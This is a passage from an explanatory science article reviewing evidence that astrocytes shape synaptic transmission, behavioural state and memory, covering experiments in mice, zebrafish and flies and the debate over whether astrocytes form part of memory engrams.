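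Noradrenaline produces some of the largest signals. Most of it comes from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of neurons in the brainstem whose axons branch through much of the brain. According to Wahis and Holt, up to 95% of the sites where these axons release noradrenaline in cortex have no synapse opposite, and many face astrocytes. A puff of air that startles a mouse is enough to activate the astrocytes' alpha-1 receptors, which are fairly sensitive to noradrenaline. Their less sensitive beta receptors respond only to prolonged stress, such as repeated foot shocks.

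### From noradrenaline to adenosine

Noradrenaline can weaken synapses for a short time, and textbooks have long explained this by its action on neurons. Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, propose a longer route:

1. Noradrenaline binds to alpha-1A receptors on an astrocyte.
2. The receptors act through Gq, and calcium rises throughout the cell.
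3. The astrocyte releases ATP, a molecule that cells use for energy but that also works as a messenger outside them.
4. Enzymes on the outer surfaces of cells strip phosphate groups from the ATP and leave adenosine. An enzyme called CD73 carries out the last step.
5. Adenosine binds to A1 receptors on the sending neuron's terminal, which then releases neurotransmitter less often.

In slices of hippocampus from adult mice, the researchers stimulated axons with pairs of pulses and recorded the response of the receiving neurons. Noradrenaline reduced the response to the first pulse and increased the size of the second response relative to the first, a sign that the axon terminals had become less likely to release transmitter.

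Recordings from single synapses confirmed this. A synapse's average response is the chance of release multiplied by the size of a successful response. If the chance falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the size stays the same, the average falls by 20%. With noradrenaline, transmission failed more often but successful responses stayed the same size, so the weakening came from the sending side.

The slices also responded to noradrenaline from their own axons. When Lefton and colleagues used light to stimulate axons from the locus coeruleus once per second, synapses weakened slightly within 20 seconds. They recovered within two minutes of the light going off.

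Two details didn't fit the idea that noradrenaline acts directly on neurons. Alpha-1A receptors normally raise calcium, which should make a terminal release more transmitter. Also, noradrenaline produced half its full effect on the synapses at about 3.5 micromolar, roughly 12 times the concentration at which it binds to the receptor. These mismatches led the team to test each kind of cell separately.

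### Removing the receptor from one kind of cell at a time

The table lists the main tests. In each, the researchers applied noradrenaline to a slice and checked whether the synapses still weakened.

| What the researchers changed | Did noradrenaline still weaken synapses? |
|---|---|
| Deleted the alpha-1A receptor from neurons | Yes, as much as usual |
| Deleted the same receptor from astrocytes | No |
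| Reduced astrocytes' calcium signals, in three different ways | Only slightly |
| Blocked A1 adenosine receptors with drugs | No |
| Added an enzyme that breaks down adenosine | No |
| Used mice without CD73 | No |
| Deleted A1 receptors from many of the sending neurons | Yes, but 59% less |

The team silenced the astrocytes in three ways: with an added protein that stops Gq receptors from raising calcium, an added pump that expels calcium from the cell, and thapsigargin, a drug that empties the cell's internal calcium stores. With the added protein, noradrenaline weakened synapses by an average of 4.8%, about 21% of its effect in the control slices. The other two methods gave similar results.

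Astrocytes could account for all of this remainder, because the first method also left about 20% of their calcium response. Alternatively, a direct action on neurons could produce the last 20 to 30% of the effect. The deletion experiments favour the first explanation. If a direct action on neurons produced a fifth of the effect, some weakening should have remained when only the astrocytes lost their receptors, but none did.

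The deletions were not perfect. In neurons that had taken up the gene-deleting virus, tests found only 46% less of the intact gene than in other cells, which by itself would make the normal result in neurons hard to interpret. But the same kind of test found only a 37% loss in astrocytes, even though their calcium response to noradrenaline had disappeared completely. The test therefore probably underestimates how much of the receptor's function the cells had lost.

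The adenosine tests are especially persuasive because they have different possible flaws. A drug that blocks A1 receptors might have side effects, but the slices from mice without CD73 were tested without that drug. Adding adenosine directly still weakened the synapses in these slices, so the receptors and terminals were working and only the supply of adenosine was missing.

In the final version, published in Science in May 2025, Lefton and colleagues call noradrenaline's effect "completely independent" of receptors on neurons. That is fair for the synapses they tested, but these were all of one type, in brain slices. The team had also blocked the main fast inhibitory receptors, so any effect through inhibitory neurons would not have appeared. Wahis and Holt note that some inhibitory neurons also have alpha-1 receptors, and suggest that these neurons work together with astrocytes.

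The experiments also did not test learning. The weakening was temporary, while memories need changes that last. In cortical experiments, however, He and colleagues found that noradrenaline can leave recently active synapses stronger. Whether that effect also passes through astrocytes is a separate question.

Quanta Magazine presents the new astrocyte research as evidence that connectomes leave out a crucial layer of regulation. They do leave it out, but a simulation might not need to include every astrocyte. If noradrenaline always weakened these synapses by the same amount, a modeller could write that rule into the synapses and leave out the astrocytes. The model would need to include astrocytes if they added something to the signal, such as a delay, a running total or a dependence on what else had happened. Experiments in fish and flies suggest that astrocytes do add something of this kind.

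### Fish that give up

Young zebrafish try to hold their position in moving water by swimming to keep up with the scenery when it drifts past. Mu, Bennett and colleagues (2019) put fish in a virtual world where swimming had no effect on the scenery. The fish struggled, then stopped. *Frustrated Fish Give Up Thanks to Glia, Not Just Neurons*, from the team's institute, Janelia, reports that fish with overactive astrocytes spent over half their time not swimming, while normal fish rarely paused.

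These cells are radial astrocytes, close relatives of the astrocytes in mammals. Each bout of failed swimming made noradrenaline neurons fire, and calcium built up in the astrocytes. When the calcium passed a threshold, the astrocytes activated neurons that suppress swimming. The calcium level was thus a rough running total of recent failures, information that no single burst of noradrenaline carried.

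Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, worked out how the astrocytes signal to the neurons. They held fish in a gel with their tails free and projected moving stripes below them. In one condition, the stripes moved backward whenever the fish swam, as they would in real life. In the other, swimming had no effect on the stripes, and the fish first swam harder, then stayed still for tens of seconds.

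Noradrenaline drove both phases through different receptors. Blocking beta receptors weakened the initial burst of effort. Blocking alpha-1 receptors, which abolishes the astrocytes' calcium response, left the burst intact but reduced giving up. Stimulating the astrocytes made the burst shorter. Noradrenaline therefore starts the burst quickly, then ends it through the slower astrocytes.

The team then engineered fish with proteins that glow in the presence of ATP or adenosine. Both chemicals rose during futile swimming. ATP can come from neurons as well as astrocytes, so the researchers looked for its source in several ways:

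- ATP rose after astrocyte calcium did, and every astrocyte calcium event came with a rise in ATP. Neuronal activity didn't reliably predict one.
- A calcium pump added only to astrocytes reduced the rise in ATP, and these fish gave up for shorter periods.
- Activating astrocytes raised ATP even when a drug had stopped neurons from firing.

Releasing extra ATP in freely swimming fish made them give up sooner under unpleasant ultraviolet light. Blocking the conversion of ATP to adenosine prevented fish from giving up, as did caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, but blocking the receptors for ATP itself did not. Caffeine had no clear effect on how often the fish struggled, so it probably hadn't just made them more energetic.

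The fish and mice share the chain from noradrenaline to adenosine, but adenosine's effect depends on the receptors it acts on. In the fish, it acted through A2B receptors, and blocking A1 receptors had no effect. It excited neurons that suppress swimming, whereas in the mouse slices it made terminals release less transmitter.

This is much better evidence of signalling than the slices alone, because the astrocytes respond to something that happens to the animal and change what it does next. Some steps are less certain, because the ATP measurements came from only four or five fish per group, caffeine has other effects, and the method for activating astrocytes reached large parts of the brain. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Lovatt and colleagues, which concluded that neurons, not astrocytes, release the adenosine that damps excitatory activity. Neurons and astrocytes could both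 release it, under different conditions.

The signal may not be specific to futility. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* reports that the same noradrenaline neurons respond when oxygen runs low, and that destroying them greatly reduces the resulting changes in swimming. The astrocytes may therefore help stop energy-intensive activity for several reasons. Stopping is also different from learning. The fish start swimming again, and neither futility study shows that they remember the failure later.

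### Opening and closing a gate in flies

Flies use octopamine and tyramine in place of noradrenaline. *More Than Mortar* describes earlier work in which these chemicals raised calcium in the astrocytes of fly larvae. The astrocytes then released a messenger, possibly ATP, that quieted nearby dopamine neurons through adenosine receptors. Larvae needed this pathway for normal startle responses and for following smells.

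Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues found that tyramine also changes what astrocytes can detect (*Adrenergic signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity*, 2024; revised version published in Science, 2025). They stopped neurons from firing and added one transmitter at a time to the larval nerve cord. The astrocytes responded to octopamine and tyramine but not to dopamine, glutamate, acetylcholine or GABA. About three minutes after a dose of tyramine, they responded to all four.

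The team identified the mechanism for dopamine. Astrocytes continually pull dopamine receptors in from their surface. Tyramine lowers the messenger cyclic AMP inside the cell, which slows this removal and leaves more receptors exposed. Raising calcium by another route didn't open the gate, so calcium alone can't explain the effect. The gates for glutamate and acetylcholine seem to work differently, since lowering cyclic AMP didn't open them.

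Dopamine normally reduced the activity of dopamine neurons in the nerve cord. After a drug had kept the astrocytes' receptors at the surface, dopamine increased that activity instead. This reversal did not occur when the astrocytes lacked the receptor. Larvae whose astrocytes had fewer dopamine receptors crawled normally but took longer to turn over when rolled onto their backs. Slowing the removal of receptors made larvae turn over faster.

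Gating could help explain why laboratories disagree about astrocytes, since whether a cell responds may depend on the signals it received a few minutes earlier. In *Gliotransmission of D-serine promotes thirst-directed behaviors in Drosophila*, for example, glutamate raised calcium in some astrocytes, lowered it in others and had no effect on the rest, all in the same fly.

There is less evidence from mammals. Guttenplan and colleagues found that noradrenaline made isolated rat astrocytes in a dish respond to doses of dopamine that had previously been too weak. The effect depended on alpha-2 receptors, whereas Lefton's pathway uses alpha-1A, so it could be a second way for noradrenaline to act through astrocytes. However, experiments on isolated cells can't establish what the effect does to a circuit.

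### The dispute over gliotransmission

Researchers have disagreed for decades about gliotransmission, the release by glial cells of chemicals that act on neurons, partly because they use the word for different claims. *Calcium Signaling and Gliotransmission in Normal vs. Reactive Astrocytes* defines it narrowly, as rapid release from vesicles, triggered by calcium, much as neurons release transmitter. An astrocyte that doesn't release chemicals this way could still affect synapses over tens of seconds, as astrocytes do in the noradrenaline experiments.

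The first evidence that astrocytes release signalling chemicals dates from 1994. Twenty years later, *What do we know about gliotransmitter release from astrocytes?* argued that this release was not an artefact, because many independent groups had observed it using many methods. It also reported that researchers still disagreed about whether the chemicals leave through vesicles or through channels in the membrane.

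Sceptics replied that the methods were weak, because researchers had often used strong, artificial stimuli to make astrocytes signal, or had studied very young animals. The animals' age is a serious problem for studies of glutamate. *Mechanisms and Functional Outcomes of Astrocytic Ca2+ Signaling* (Cheli, Angeliu and Paez, 2026) explains that young astrocytes detect glutamate through a receptor called mGluR5, which mostly disappears after a mouse's first three weeks. Results from young brain slices may therefore not apply to adults.

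In 2018, Todd Fiacco and Ken McCarthy argued that healthy brains don't use gliotransmission. In a paper published alongside theirs, Iaroslav Savtchouk and Andrea Volterra replied that the negative experiments had relied on tools too crude to rule it out.

Much of the argument concerned mice without IP3R2, the main channel through which IP3 releases calcium inside astrocytes. Their astrocytes lack large calcium signals, but researchers found normal excitatory transmission in the hippocampus. Artificially raising calcium in the astrocytes of other mice didn't change transmission either. Both results are surprising if astrocytes regulate synapses through calcium.

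Supporters can answer that mice without IP3R2 keep many of the small calcium signals in the fine branches closest to synapses. This is a good defence of local signalling, but it doesn't explain why adding large signals had no effect. Guttenplan's work partly explains it, since different ways of raising calcium can have different consequences in the same cell. Lefton and colleagues showed that noradrenaline's effect needs astrocyte calcium, but it may also need something that an artificial stimulus doesn't provide. The conflict will remain until researchers compare noradrenaline with artificial stimulation in the same slices.

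The slow inward currents sometimes seen in neurons are another proposed sign of gliotransmission. Many researchers had attributed them to glutamate from astrocytes, but *Functional Astrocyte Heterogeneity and Implications for Their Role in Shaping Neurotransmission* reports a later study that found no relation between these currents and astrocyte activity.

De Ceglia, Ledonne and colleagues (2023) strengthened the case for fast glutamate release in *Specialized astrocytes mediate glutamatergic gliotransmission in the CNS*. They sorted hippocampal astrocytes into nine groups by which genes were active, and found that one group had the machinery to load glutamate into vesicles and release it. When they stimulated only the astrocytes, some released glutamate at particular spots in less than a second. Deleting the astrocytes' VGLUT1, a protein that fills vesicles with glutamate, suppressed this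 release.

If only some astrocytes release glutamate, that would explain why experiments in different places have given different results. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because supporters can attribute any negative result to the wrong choice of cells. The deletion of VGLUT1 is therefore valuable because it gives other laboratories a specific test to repeat. Savtchouk and Volterra, who defended gliotransmission in 2018, were both on the team, so a replication by sceptics would be especially convincing.

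*Astrocyte control of the entorhinal cortex‐dentate gyrus circuit* describes glutamate release as well supported at one set of synapses leading into the hippocampus. *Revealing the contribution of astrocytes to glutamatergic neuronal transmission* is more cautious, noting that most evidence comes from brain slices and cells in dishes. The slower route through ATP and adenosine now has stronger support than fast glutamate release, including evidence from behaving animals. This evidence doesn't settle the narrower dispute, because neither Lefton nor Chen established whether the ATP leaves astrocytes through vesicles.

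### Supplies that memory depends on

Some of the best evidence linking astrocytes to memory involves substances that look more like supplies than signals, such as D-serine. To start LTP, NMDA receptors need an active receiving neuron and must bind both glutamate and a second molecule, often D-serine. The amount of D-serine near a synapse can therefore determine whether the synapse is able to strengthen.

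Fernández-Rodrigo, García-Vilela and colleagues (2026) interfered with D-serine production in mice, as Martin (2026) recounts in *Un aminoácido producido por las células que rodean a las neuronas*. They removed PI3Kα, a protein that helps regulate metabolism, from astrocytes. The astrocytes took up less glucose and made less L-serine, the raw material for D-serine. Synapses became less able to change, and the mice did worse on tests of spatial memory.

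The researchers then added L-serine to the mice's food for several weeks, and the mice's performance recovered. Food can't deliver serine to one synapse just when that synapse needs to change, so the recovery suggests that a steady supply is enough. If so, the astrocytes' production of L-serine is permissive, meaning that it allows synapses to change without determining which ones change or when. The timing could still come from a later step, when cells convert L-serine into D-serine and release it. Researchers disagree about how much of this neurons do themselves.

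Other experiments do suggest a timed release. Squires and Park describe a pathway in which acetylcholine raises calcium in hippocampal astrocytes, which then release D-serine, and nearby synapses strengthen more easily. In the fear experiments mentioned earlier, activating Gq in astrocytes also improved memory through D-serine. These results show that astrocytes can adjust how readily synapses strengthen, but glutamate and the receiving neuron's activity could still determine which synapses do.

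Lactate presents a similar problem. Astrocytes turn glucose into lactate and pass it to neurons, which use it as fuel. Suzuki and colleagues (2011) reduced the transporters that carry lactate out of astrocytes in the rat hippocampus, and the rats lost long-term memories. Supplying lactate rescued memory, but glucose with the same energy content did not. When the researchers reduced the transporter that carries lactate into neurons, even added lactate didn't help.

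The failure of glucose shows that memory needed lactate in particular, or at least a fuel that neurons could use as quickly. It doesn't show that lactate carries information. Noradrenaline can make astrocytes supply more lactate, so the supply may increase just when something important happens. Lactate would then help control when the brain learns, while other signals determined what it learns.

Support and signalling overlap, because an astrocyte responding to noradrenaline can both deliver fuel and release ATP as a signal. Some researchers also propose that particular groups of astrocytes help store individual memories, which would require far more specific signals than any described above.

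### Human glia in mice

Human astrocytes are larger than mouse astrocytes and have more branches. In *Forebrain Engraftment by Human Glial Progenitor Cells Enhances Synaptic Plasticity and Learning in Adult Mice*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2013) tested whether human astrocytes would change how a mouse learns. They transplanted human glial progenitors, immature cells that develop into glia, into the brains of newborn mice. By adulthood, the mice had many human astrocytes, which connected to the mouse astrocytes but kept their human size and shape. Calcium signals spread through the human astrocytes about three times as fast as through mouse astrocytes.

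LTP was stronger in these mice. They also learned faster in a maze, were better at noticing when an object had moved, and learned more quickly to fear a tone or place paired with a shock. Mice that received progenitors from other mice showed no improvement, so neither the surgery nor simply having extra cells can explain the result.

The experiment can't establish that human astrocytes are part of what makes people intelligent. Many of the human cells were still progenitors, so astrocytes may not account for all of the improvement. The host mice had weakened immune systems so that they would tolerate the transplant, and the researchers linked the improvement to TNF-alpha, an immune messenger that adds glutamate receptors to synapses. Human cells in a mouse's brain might release unusual amounts of it. Grafts from a third species, such as rats, would help to separate the effect of human cells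 from the effect of foreign ones.

A simple increase in fear or activity is unlikely to explain the results across this range of tests. But a general increase in the strength of synapses, or in how easily they change, could speed up learning in every test without carrying any information about the maze, the object or the tone.

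## Do astrocytes hold part of a memory?

Some researchers claim that each memory recruits its own group of astrocytes, and that these cells are part of the trace the memory leaves in the brain. They call such a group an astroengram, after the engram, the set of cells that an experience changes and whose reactivation produces recall. Their claim goes further than saying that astrocytes improve learning in general, which astrocytes could do without responding differently to different memories.

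Researchers use two tests to decide whether a group of cells is an engram. Activating the cells should produce recall, and silencing them should prevent it. *Are parts of the memory trace found in the 'astroengram?'* (Brzostowicki, 2026) describes how neurons passed both tests. In 2009 Sheena Josselyn's group destroyed the neurons that fear learning had recruited in mice, and the memory disappeared. Destroying a similar number of random neurons had no effect. In 2012 Steve Ramirez and colleagues activated neurons linked to a fear memory, and the mice froze, a fear response researchers use to measure fear memory, in a place where they had never received a shock.

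To find the right cells, researchers often use c-Fos, a gene that switches on in neurons and some astrocytes after they have been active. They engineer mice so that if a cell switches on c-Fos while a particular drug is present, it also starts making a chosen protein. The protein can be a coloured label or a designer receptor that lets researchers change the cell's activity days later by injecting a second drug.

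### Astrocytes that respond to a shock

Williamson and colleagues (2024), in Benjamin Deneen's laboratory at Baylor College of Medicine, applied both tests to astrocytes in the hippocampus. They gave mice repeated mild foot shocks in a chamber. Ninety minutes later, 2 to 3% of these astrocytes contained c-Fos, according to The Transmitter's *Astrocytes star in memory storage, recall*. Over the whole experiment, the team labelled 10 to 20% of the astrocytes in two parts of the hippocampus.

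When the researchers activated the labelled astrocytes in a neutral place, the mice froze. Activating other astrocytes had no effect on behaviour. The labelled cells also contained extra NFIA, a protein that controls other genes. After the team deleted the NFIA gene from these cells, the mice no longer recalled the shocks. A member of the team told Texas Children's Hospital that the mice could still recall other memories.

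These results are nearly as strong as the evidence for neurons. However, mice without NFIA in the labelled astrocytes still showed the fear memory when the researchers activated the engram neurons directly, so the memory had survived and only its normal retrieval had failed. In 2009, by contrast, destroying the neurons had erased the memory.

The effect could be limited to one memory even if astrocytes only support the neurons beside them. The researchers had labelled astrocytes that surround synapses of the engram neurons, which store this memory, so disabling those astrocytes would harm it more than other memories. Activating them also made the engram neurons more active. Josselyn told The Transmitter that the astrocytes may act as a pointer to the engram. Deneen told Popular Science (*‘Swiss army knife’ of the brain*) that the laboratory was still "struggling" with how its findings fit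 engram theory.

In another experiment, the team deleted c-Fos from hippocampal astrocytes, which weakened both recall and the strengthening of synapses. Yongjie Yang, a neuroscientist outside the team, points out that the deletion came before training, so it may have harmed the astrocytes in a general way unrelated to this memory.

### A preference for one dispenser

Labelling with c-Fos marks cells that were active at any time over several hours. Marta Navarrete's team at the Cajal Neuroscience Center built a more precise tool called AstroLight. Serra (2024) explains in *Catching astrocyte ensembles* that the usual ways of controlling astrocytes affect the whole population, which makes it hard to learn what any small group does. AstroLight uses three viruses to add genes to astrocytes. An astrocyte then makes the chosen protein only if its calcium is high while blue light is shining on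 it.

*Astrocyte Ensembles Manipulated with Astrolight Tune Cue-Motivated Behavior* describes an experiment using AstroLight in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where dopamine makes recently active spines grow. The researchers taught mice that a light signalled sugar water from dispensers on either side of a chamber, and the mice came to prefer one dispenser. The astrocytes first responded when the mice drank, and with training also responded to the light. On the eighth day, the researchers labelled the astrocytes that were active as the reward arrived.

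Activating these astrocytes later, with either light or a designer receptor, made the mice favour their preferred dispenser even more. When the researchers instead gave the labelled cells a pump that removes calcium, the mice visited the two dispensers more evenly.

The methods agree, so this is good evidence that the labelled astrocytes influence the choice, but it is weaker evidence that they store what the mouse learned. The mice already preferred one dispenser, and a stronger desire for sugar could exaggerate that preference without adding any information about which side to visit. Also, removing calcium only weakened the preference, whereas destroying engram neurons had abolished a memory.

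*An astrocytic ensemble at vHip-NAc synapses modulates cognitive impairments* (2025) describes a later experiment with AstroLight on astrocytes beside synapses that connect the hippocampus to the nucleus accumbens. Mice had trouble with spatial learning after repeated doses of THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. THC also raised calcium in these astrocytes, and reducing that rise in this group alone prevented the learning problem. A small group of astrocytes can therefore affect learning a great deal, whether or not it stores part of a memory.

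### Fear primes the cells and recall triggers them

In *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory*, a 2025 paper from Jun Nagai's laboratory at RIKEN in Japan, Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues looked for astrocytes with active c-Fos in 677 regions covering about 81% of the mouse brain. Mice explored a chamber for 15 minutes a day for three days, then received three shocks there on the fourth. A day later, some returned to the chamber for three minutes without shocks.

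Neurons switched on c-Fos both after the shocks and after the return visit. Astrocytes hardly responded to the shocks, but many switched on c-Fos after the return visit, especially in the amygdala, a region central to fear. The difference was more than thirtyfold when the researchers labelled cells over several hours, and about twofold when they measured gene activity at one moment. Mice that received shocks but stayed in their home cages the next day did not show the increase, so it wasn't simply a delayed response to the shocks.

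Dewa and colleagues explain the difference in two steps. First, fear primes astrocytes in the amygdala, which make more of two noradrenaline receptors, alpha-1A and beta-1, in the hours and days after the shocks. Activity of the beta-1 gene roughly doubled for up to three days and was back to normal by day 14. The alpha-1A gene followed a less regular course, so the researchers gave each cell a combined score by multiplying its levels of the two, each measured relative to the usual level. The score peaked one day after the shocks, as did the number of astrocytes that responded to a return visit.

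Recall then activates the primed astrocytes. When a mouse returned to the chamber, noradrenaline in the amygdala rose about as high as it had after a shock, but took 13.5 minutes to fall by half, compared with 4.3 minutes after the shock. Engram neurons became active at the same time and released glutamate. When an astrocyte with extra receptors gets both signals, it makes more cyclic AMP, switches on c-Fos, and produces and releases IGFBP2, a protein that affects synapses.

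The researchers tested whether both signals were necessary. Activating either the noradrenaline neurons or the amygdala neurons alone labelled few astrocytes, but activating both labelled many. During recall, silencing the noradrenaline neurons, the amygdala neurons or just the amygdala's engram neurons reduced the number of labelled astrocytes. Deleting either receptor from the astrocytes also reduced it.

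The team tested what the triggered astrocytes do for memory by giving them a protein that blocks signals from some of their receptors. The 11 treated mice froze less at a second recall, while 13 controls froze as much as before. In another experiment, the team gave amygdala astrocytes extra beta-1 receptors, which tripled the number of astrocytes that responded to recall and made the mice's memory stronger but less precise. After a single shock, these mice froze a normal amount at the first recall and more than controls at the second. After three shocks, they also froze more than controls in a different, harmless chamber.

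Dewa and colleagues conclude that astrocytes probably don't store the experience itself, because interfering with them left the first recall unchanged. The blocking experiment can't support this conclusion, since the astrocytes received the blocking protein only after the first recall. The experiment with extra receptors is better evidence, because the astrocytes already had those receptors when the mice first returned to the chamber.

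The paper compares the primed state to an eligibility trace, though this one lasts days and involves whole cells instead of single synapses. On this account, the astrocytes hold the information that something frightening happened recently. Which memory they stabilise seems to depend on which engram neurons are active at recall. A copy of the brain that recorded only synapses would miss the primed state, so predictions based on it could be wrong about which memories would last.

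### Did the shock activate astrocytes, or the unfamiliar room?

Williamson and colleagues found that conditioning switched on c-Fos in hippocampal astrocytes, but Dewa and colleagues found very little c-Fos there. Dewa's group suspected that the difference came from novelty, because their mice had already spent 45 minutes in the chamber, while Williamson's had not got used to theirs before the shocks. When Dewa's group conditioned other mice in an unfamiliar chamber, astrocytes in many regions switched on c-Fos, including in CA1, one of the two areas where Williamson and colleagues had labelled cells.

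Deneen disputes this explanation in The Transmitter's *Engrams in amygdala lean on astrocytes to solidify memories*. The two laboratories labelled cells differently, and in Deneen's experiments the astrocytes' c-Fos response faded after a few hours. Deneen also suggests that astrocytes may behave differently in the hippocampus than in the amygdala.

Williamson's labelled astrocytes could still be relevant to memory if they were responding to novelty, which is a plausible explanation. A mouse shocked in an unfamiliar chamber has to learn what the chamber is like as well as that it is dangerous. Astrocytes in the hippocampus could be responding to learning about the chamber, or merely to the arousal that anything new produces. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by labelling astrocytes in a new chamber without shocks, then activating them somewhere else. If the mice froze, the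 labelled cells would be producing alarm without any fear memory to recall.

### Astrocytes and the rise and fall of fear

Bukalo, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Astrocytes enable amygdala neural representations supporting memory*, tracked astrocytes in the amygdala as mice gained and lost fear of a noise. They played the mice three bursts of noise, each ending with a shock. They then played the noise many times without a shock until the mice froze less, a process called extinction. When the mice went back to the original chamber, they feared the noise again.

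During training, the astrocytes' calcium rose in response to the shock but not the noise. The next day it rose in response to the noise alone. This response shrank during extinction and recovered when the fear returned. It was slower and longer-lasting than the neurons' response.

The researchers then changed the astrocytes' calcium with two designer receptors. One, hM3Dq, raised calcium for about ten minutes and then kept it low for at least two hours. Mice tested during this quiet period froze less at the noise than controls did. The other receptor, hM4Di, increased the astrocytes' response to the noise, and the mice froze more. Both treatments impaired extinction. The drug that activates hM3Dq did not affect the memory when given before or just after training, so keeping the astrocytes quiet seems to have interfered with retrieving the memory rather than forming it.

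Quieting the astrocytes also reduced the number of amygdala neurons that the noise excited, and the average neuron carried about a third less information about whether the noise was playing. In a separate test, the team used a calcium pump to quiet the astrocytes. The noise then triggered responses in fewer of the neurons that send signals from the amygdala to the prefrontal cortex, which helps control the response to fear.

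Lindsay Halladay, one of the senior authors, said in Rajalakshmi (2026), *The brain cells long called 'support' found to be critical*, that astrocytes "encode and maintain neural fear signaling". The experiments support "maintain" better than "encode". A computer program could detect from the astrocytes' calcium whether the noise was playing, but the calcium could just reflect the activity of nearby neurons. The treatments also affected astrocytes throughout the area, so they can't show whether different memories use different astrocytes.

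### Ordered waves of calcium

Ramirez, whose 2012 experiment helped establish the neuronal engram, has since studied astrocytes. Senne, Suthard and colleagues (2024), in *A hippocampal astrocytic sequence emerges during learning and memory*, watched hundreds of hippocampal astrocytes through a lens in the brains of seven mice. After each of four shocks, calcium peaked at different times in different astrocytes, within about 4.7 seconds in half of them and after more than 16 seconds in a tenth. The order of the peaks after the first and third shocks matched the order after the second and fourth.

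This resembles the behaviour of time cells, hippocampal neurons that fire one after another, marking how much time has passed. The order alone isn't evidence of memory, since some astrocytes might always respond more slowly than others. But the next day, without any shocks, ordered bursts of calcium appeared in the four mice that returned to the same chamber. The three mice in a new chamber also had bursts, but in a much less consistent order.

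Hunterton (2026) reports in *Your brain's support cells keep their own time* that the published version, which appeared in September 2026, used 14 mice and found the same pattern. The sequences aren't just a sign of freezing, because the mice froze slightly less during them than at other times. But nobody has blocked the sequences to see whether memory suffers, and neurons may be driving them. Noradrenaline could also contribute. Dewa and colleagues found that it stayed high for longer when mice returned to the place where they had received shocks than when they entered a neutral one, and a stronger shared signal might make the astrocytes respond in a more regular order.

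### Keeping a memory for two weeks

Researchers can also look for astrocytes' role by testing memories at different ages. In *Astrocytic ankyrin-2 enables memory persistence in the mouse hippocampus*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) deleted the gene for ankyrin-2, a protein that helps cells keep their shape, from the astrocytes of adult mice. The mice froze as much as controls one day after receiving shocks, but less than controls after 14 days. Deleting the gene only from hippocampal astrocytes had the same effect.

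Without ankyrin-2, astrocytes were smaller, had fewer branches and made fewer contacts with engram neurons. Synapses worked normally at first, and LTP was normal for an hour after a burst of stimulation but had faded by the third hour. The team also built a light-activated receptor that switches on one of the growth signals that shape astrocytes. AlphaGalileo's *Scientists Discover How Astrocytes Help Memories Last* reports that activating it strengthened older memories without changing recent ones.

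Astrocytes evidently help memories last. But the mice lost ankyrin-2 before training, so the astrocytes could have mattered when the memory formed, during the following two weeks, or both. The mice also forgot where an object was within two days, which suggests that memory in general needs healthy astrocytes. If so, ankyrin-2 is permissive, like the enzymes that keep synapses strong.

### Storing a memory or helping neurons retrieve it

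The table compares the experiments that activated or disabled astrocytes with the neuronal standard.

| Cells | Effect of activating them | Effect of disabling them |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recruited by fear learning (2009 and 2012) | Freezing in a place with no history of shocks | Memory erased |
| Labelled hippocampal astrocytes (Williamson) | Freezing in a neutral place | Recall blocked, but activating engram neurons still produced it |
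| Labelled astrocytes in the nucleus accumbens (AstroLight) | Stronger preference for the favoured dispenser | Weaker preference |
| Amygdala astrocytes labelled at recall (Dewa) | Not tested | Less freezing at the second recall; effect on the first not tested |
| Amygdala astrocytes in general (Bukalo) | More freezing at the noise | Less freezing at the noise |

Most of these experiments use fear, which makes it hard to distinguish a memory from an emotional state. Ciaran Murphy-Royal's group at the University of Montreal reduced the receptors for adrenaline-like signals on amygdala astrocytes, and the mice became bold enough to peer over the edge of a raised platform. *Astrocytic determinant of the fate of long‐term memory* (Yamao and Matsui, 2024) reports that activating amygdala astrocytes with light was enough to make mice show aversion. A mouse that freezes when researchers activate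 its astrocytes may therefore be afraid without remembering anything.

Fear can't explain all the results. The AstroLight mice were choosing between sources of sugar water, and Williamson's mice lost one memory but kept others. Bukalo and colleagues found that quieting amygdala astrocytes didn't change several standard measures of anxiety, but those astrocytes might still control how much fear a remembered noise produces.

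The tools raise further doubts. Bukalo's results show that a receptor meant to activate astrocytes can leave them unusually quiet half an hour later, so the same injection could have opposite effects depending on the timing of the test. The AstroLight team used a receptor of this kind, but it probably did activate the cells, because its effect matched that of light and was the opposite of the calcium pump's. Meron Asher and Goshen (2025) warn in *Astrocytes as Active Participants in Memory* that the usual light-sensitive protein doesn't imitate natural activity in astrocytes either. In one experiment they review, using it to stimulate hippocampal astrocytes in the hour after training released ATP, which turned into adenosine and weakened the memory.

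Calcium signals can also spread from labelled astrocytes to unlabelled ones, because channels called gap junctions connect neighbouring cells. Williamson's control experiment suggests that the signals didn't spread widely. If they had, activating unrelated astrocytes should have activated the labelled ones too and made the mice freeze, but it didn't.

A more basic difficulty is that astrocytes affect behaviour through neurons. Activating Williamson's labelled astrocytes excited the engram neurons, and activating engram neurons is already known to produce recall. The astrocytes might contribute no more to the memory than an electrode placed beside those neurons would. Their anatomy also makes it harder for them to store details. *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity* (Yamamoto and Takano, 2025) reports that the thinnest astrocyte branches surround about 90% of excitatory synapses in clusters and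 only about 10% individually. Theorists have proposed ways for astrocytes to store information despite this, but these experiments don't test those proposals.

The researchers disagree about what they have found. Navarrete, whose team proposed the astroengram in a 2026 article, told Brzostowicki that astrocytes are "necessary and also sufficient for memory", because activating them and silencing them each changed behaviour. But Navarrete says nobody knows whether astrocytes store memories or only support them. Nagai thinks it is "too early to say astrocytes are part of the engram", and that neurons remain its core while astrocytes probably help control access to it.

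Ramirez is willing to "bet the house" that astrocytes play a causal role in memory, and thinks they may process some aspects of memory in parallel with neurons or even separately from them. Murphy-Royal is more sceptical, and points out that the astrocyte response in Nagai's study fades within about two weeks, while some memories last a lifetime.

The evidence so far best fits Nagai's view. Astrocytes affect whether mice retrieve a memory, how long it lasts and how precise it is. None of the experiments shows that changing astrocytes changes what the mouse remembers.

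### An experiment that could decide

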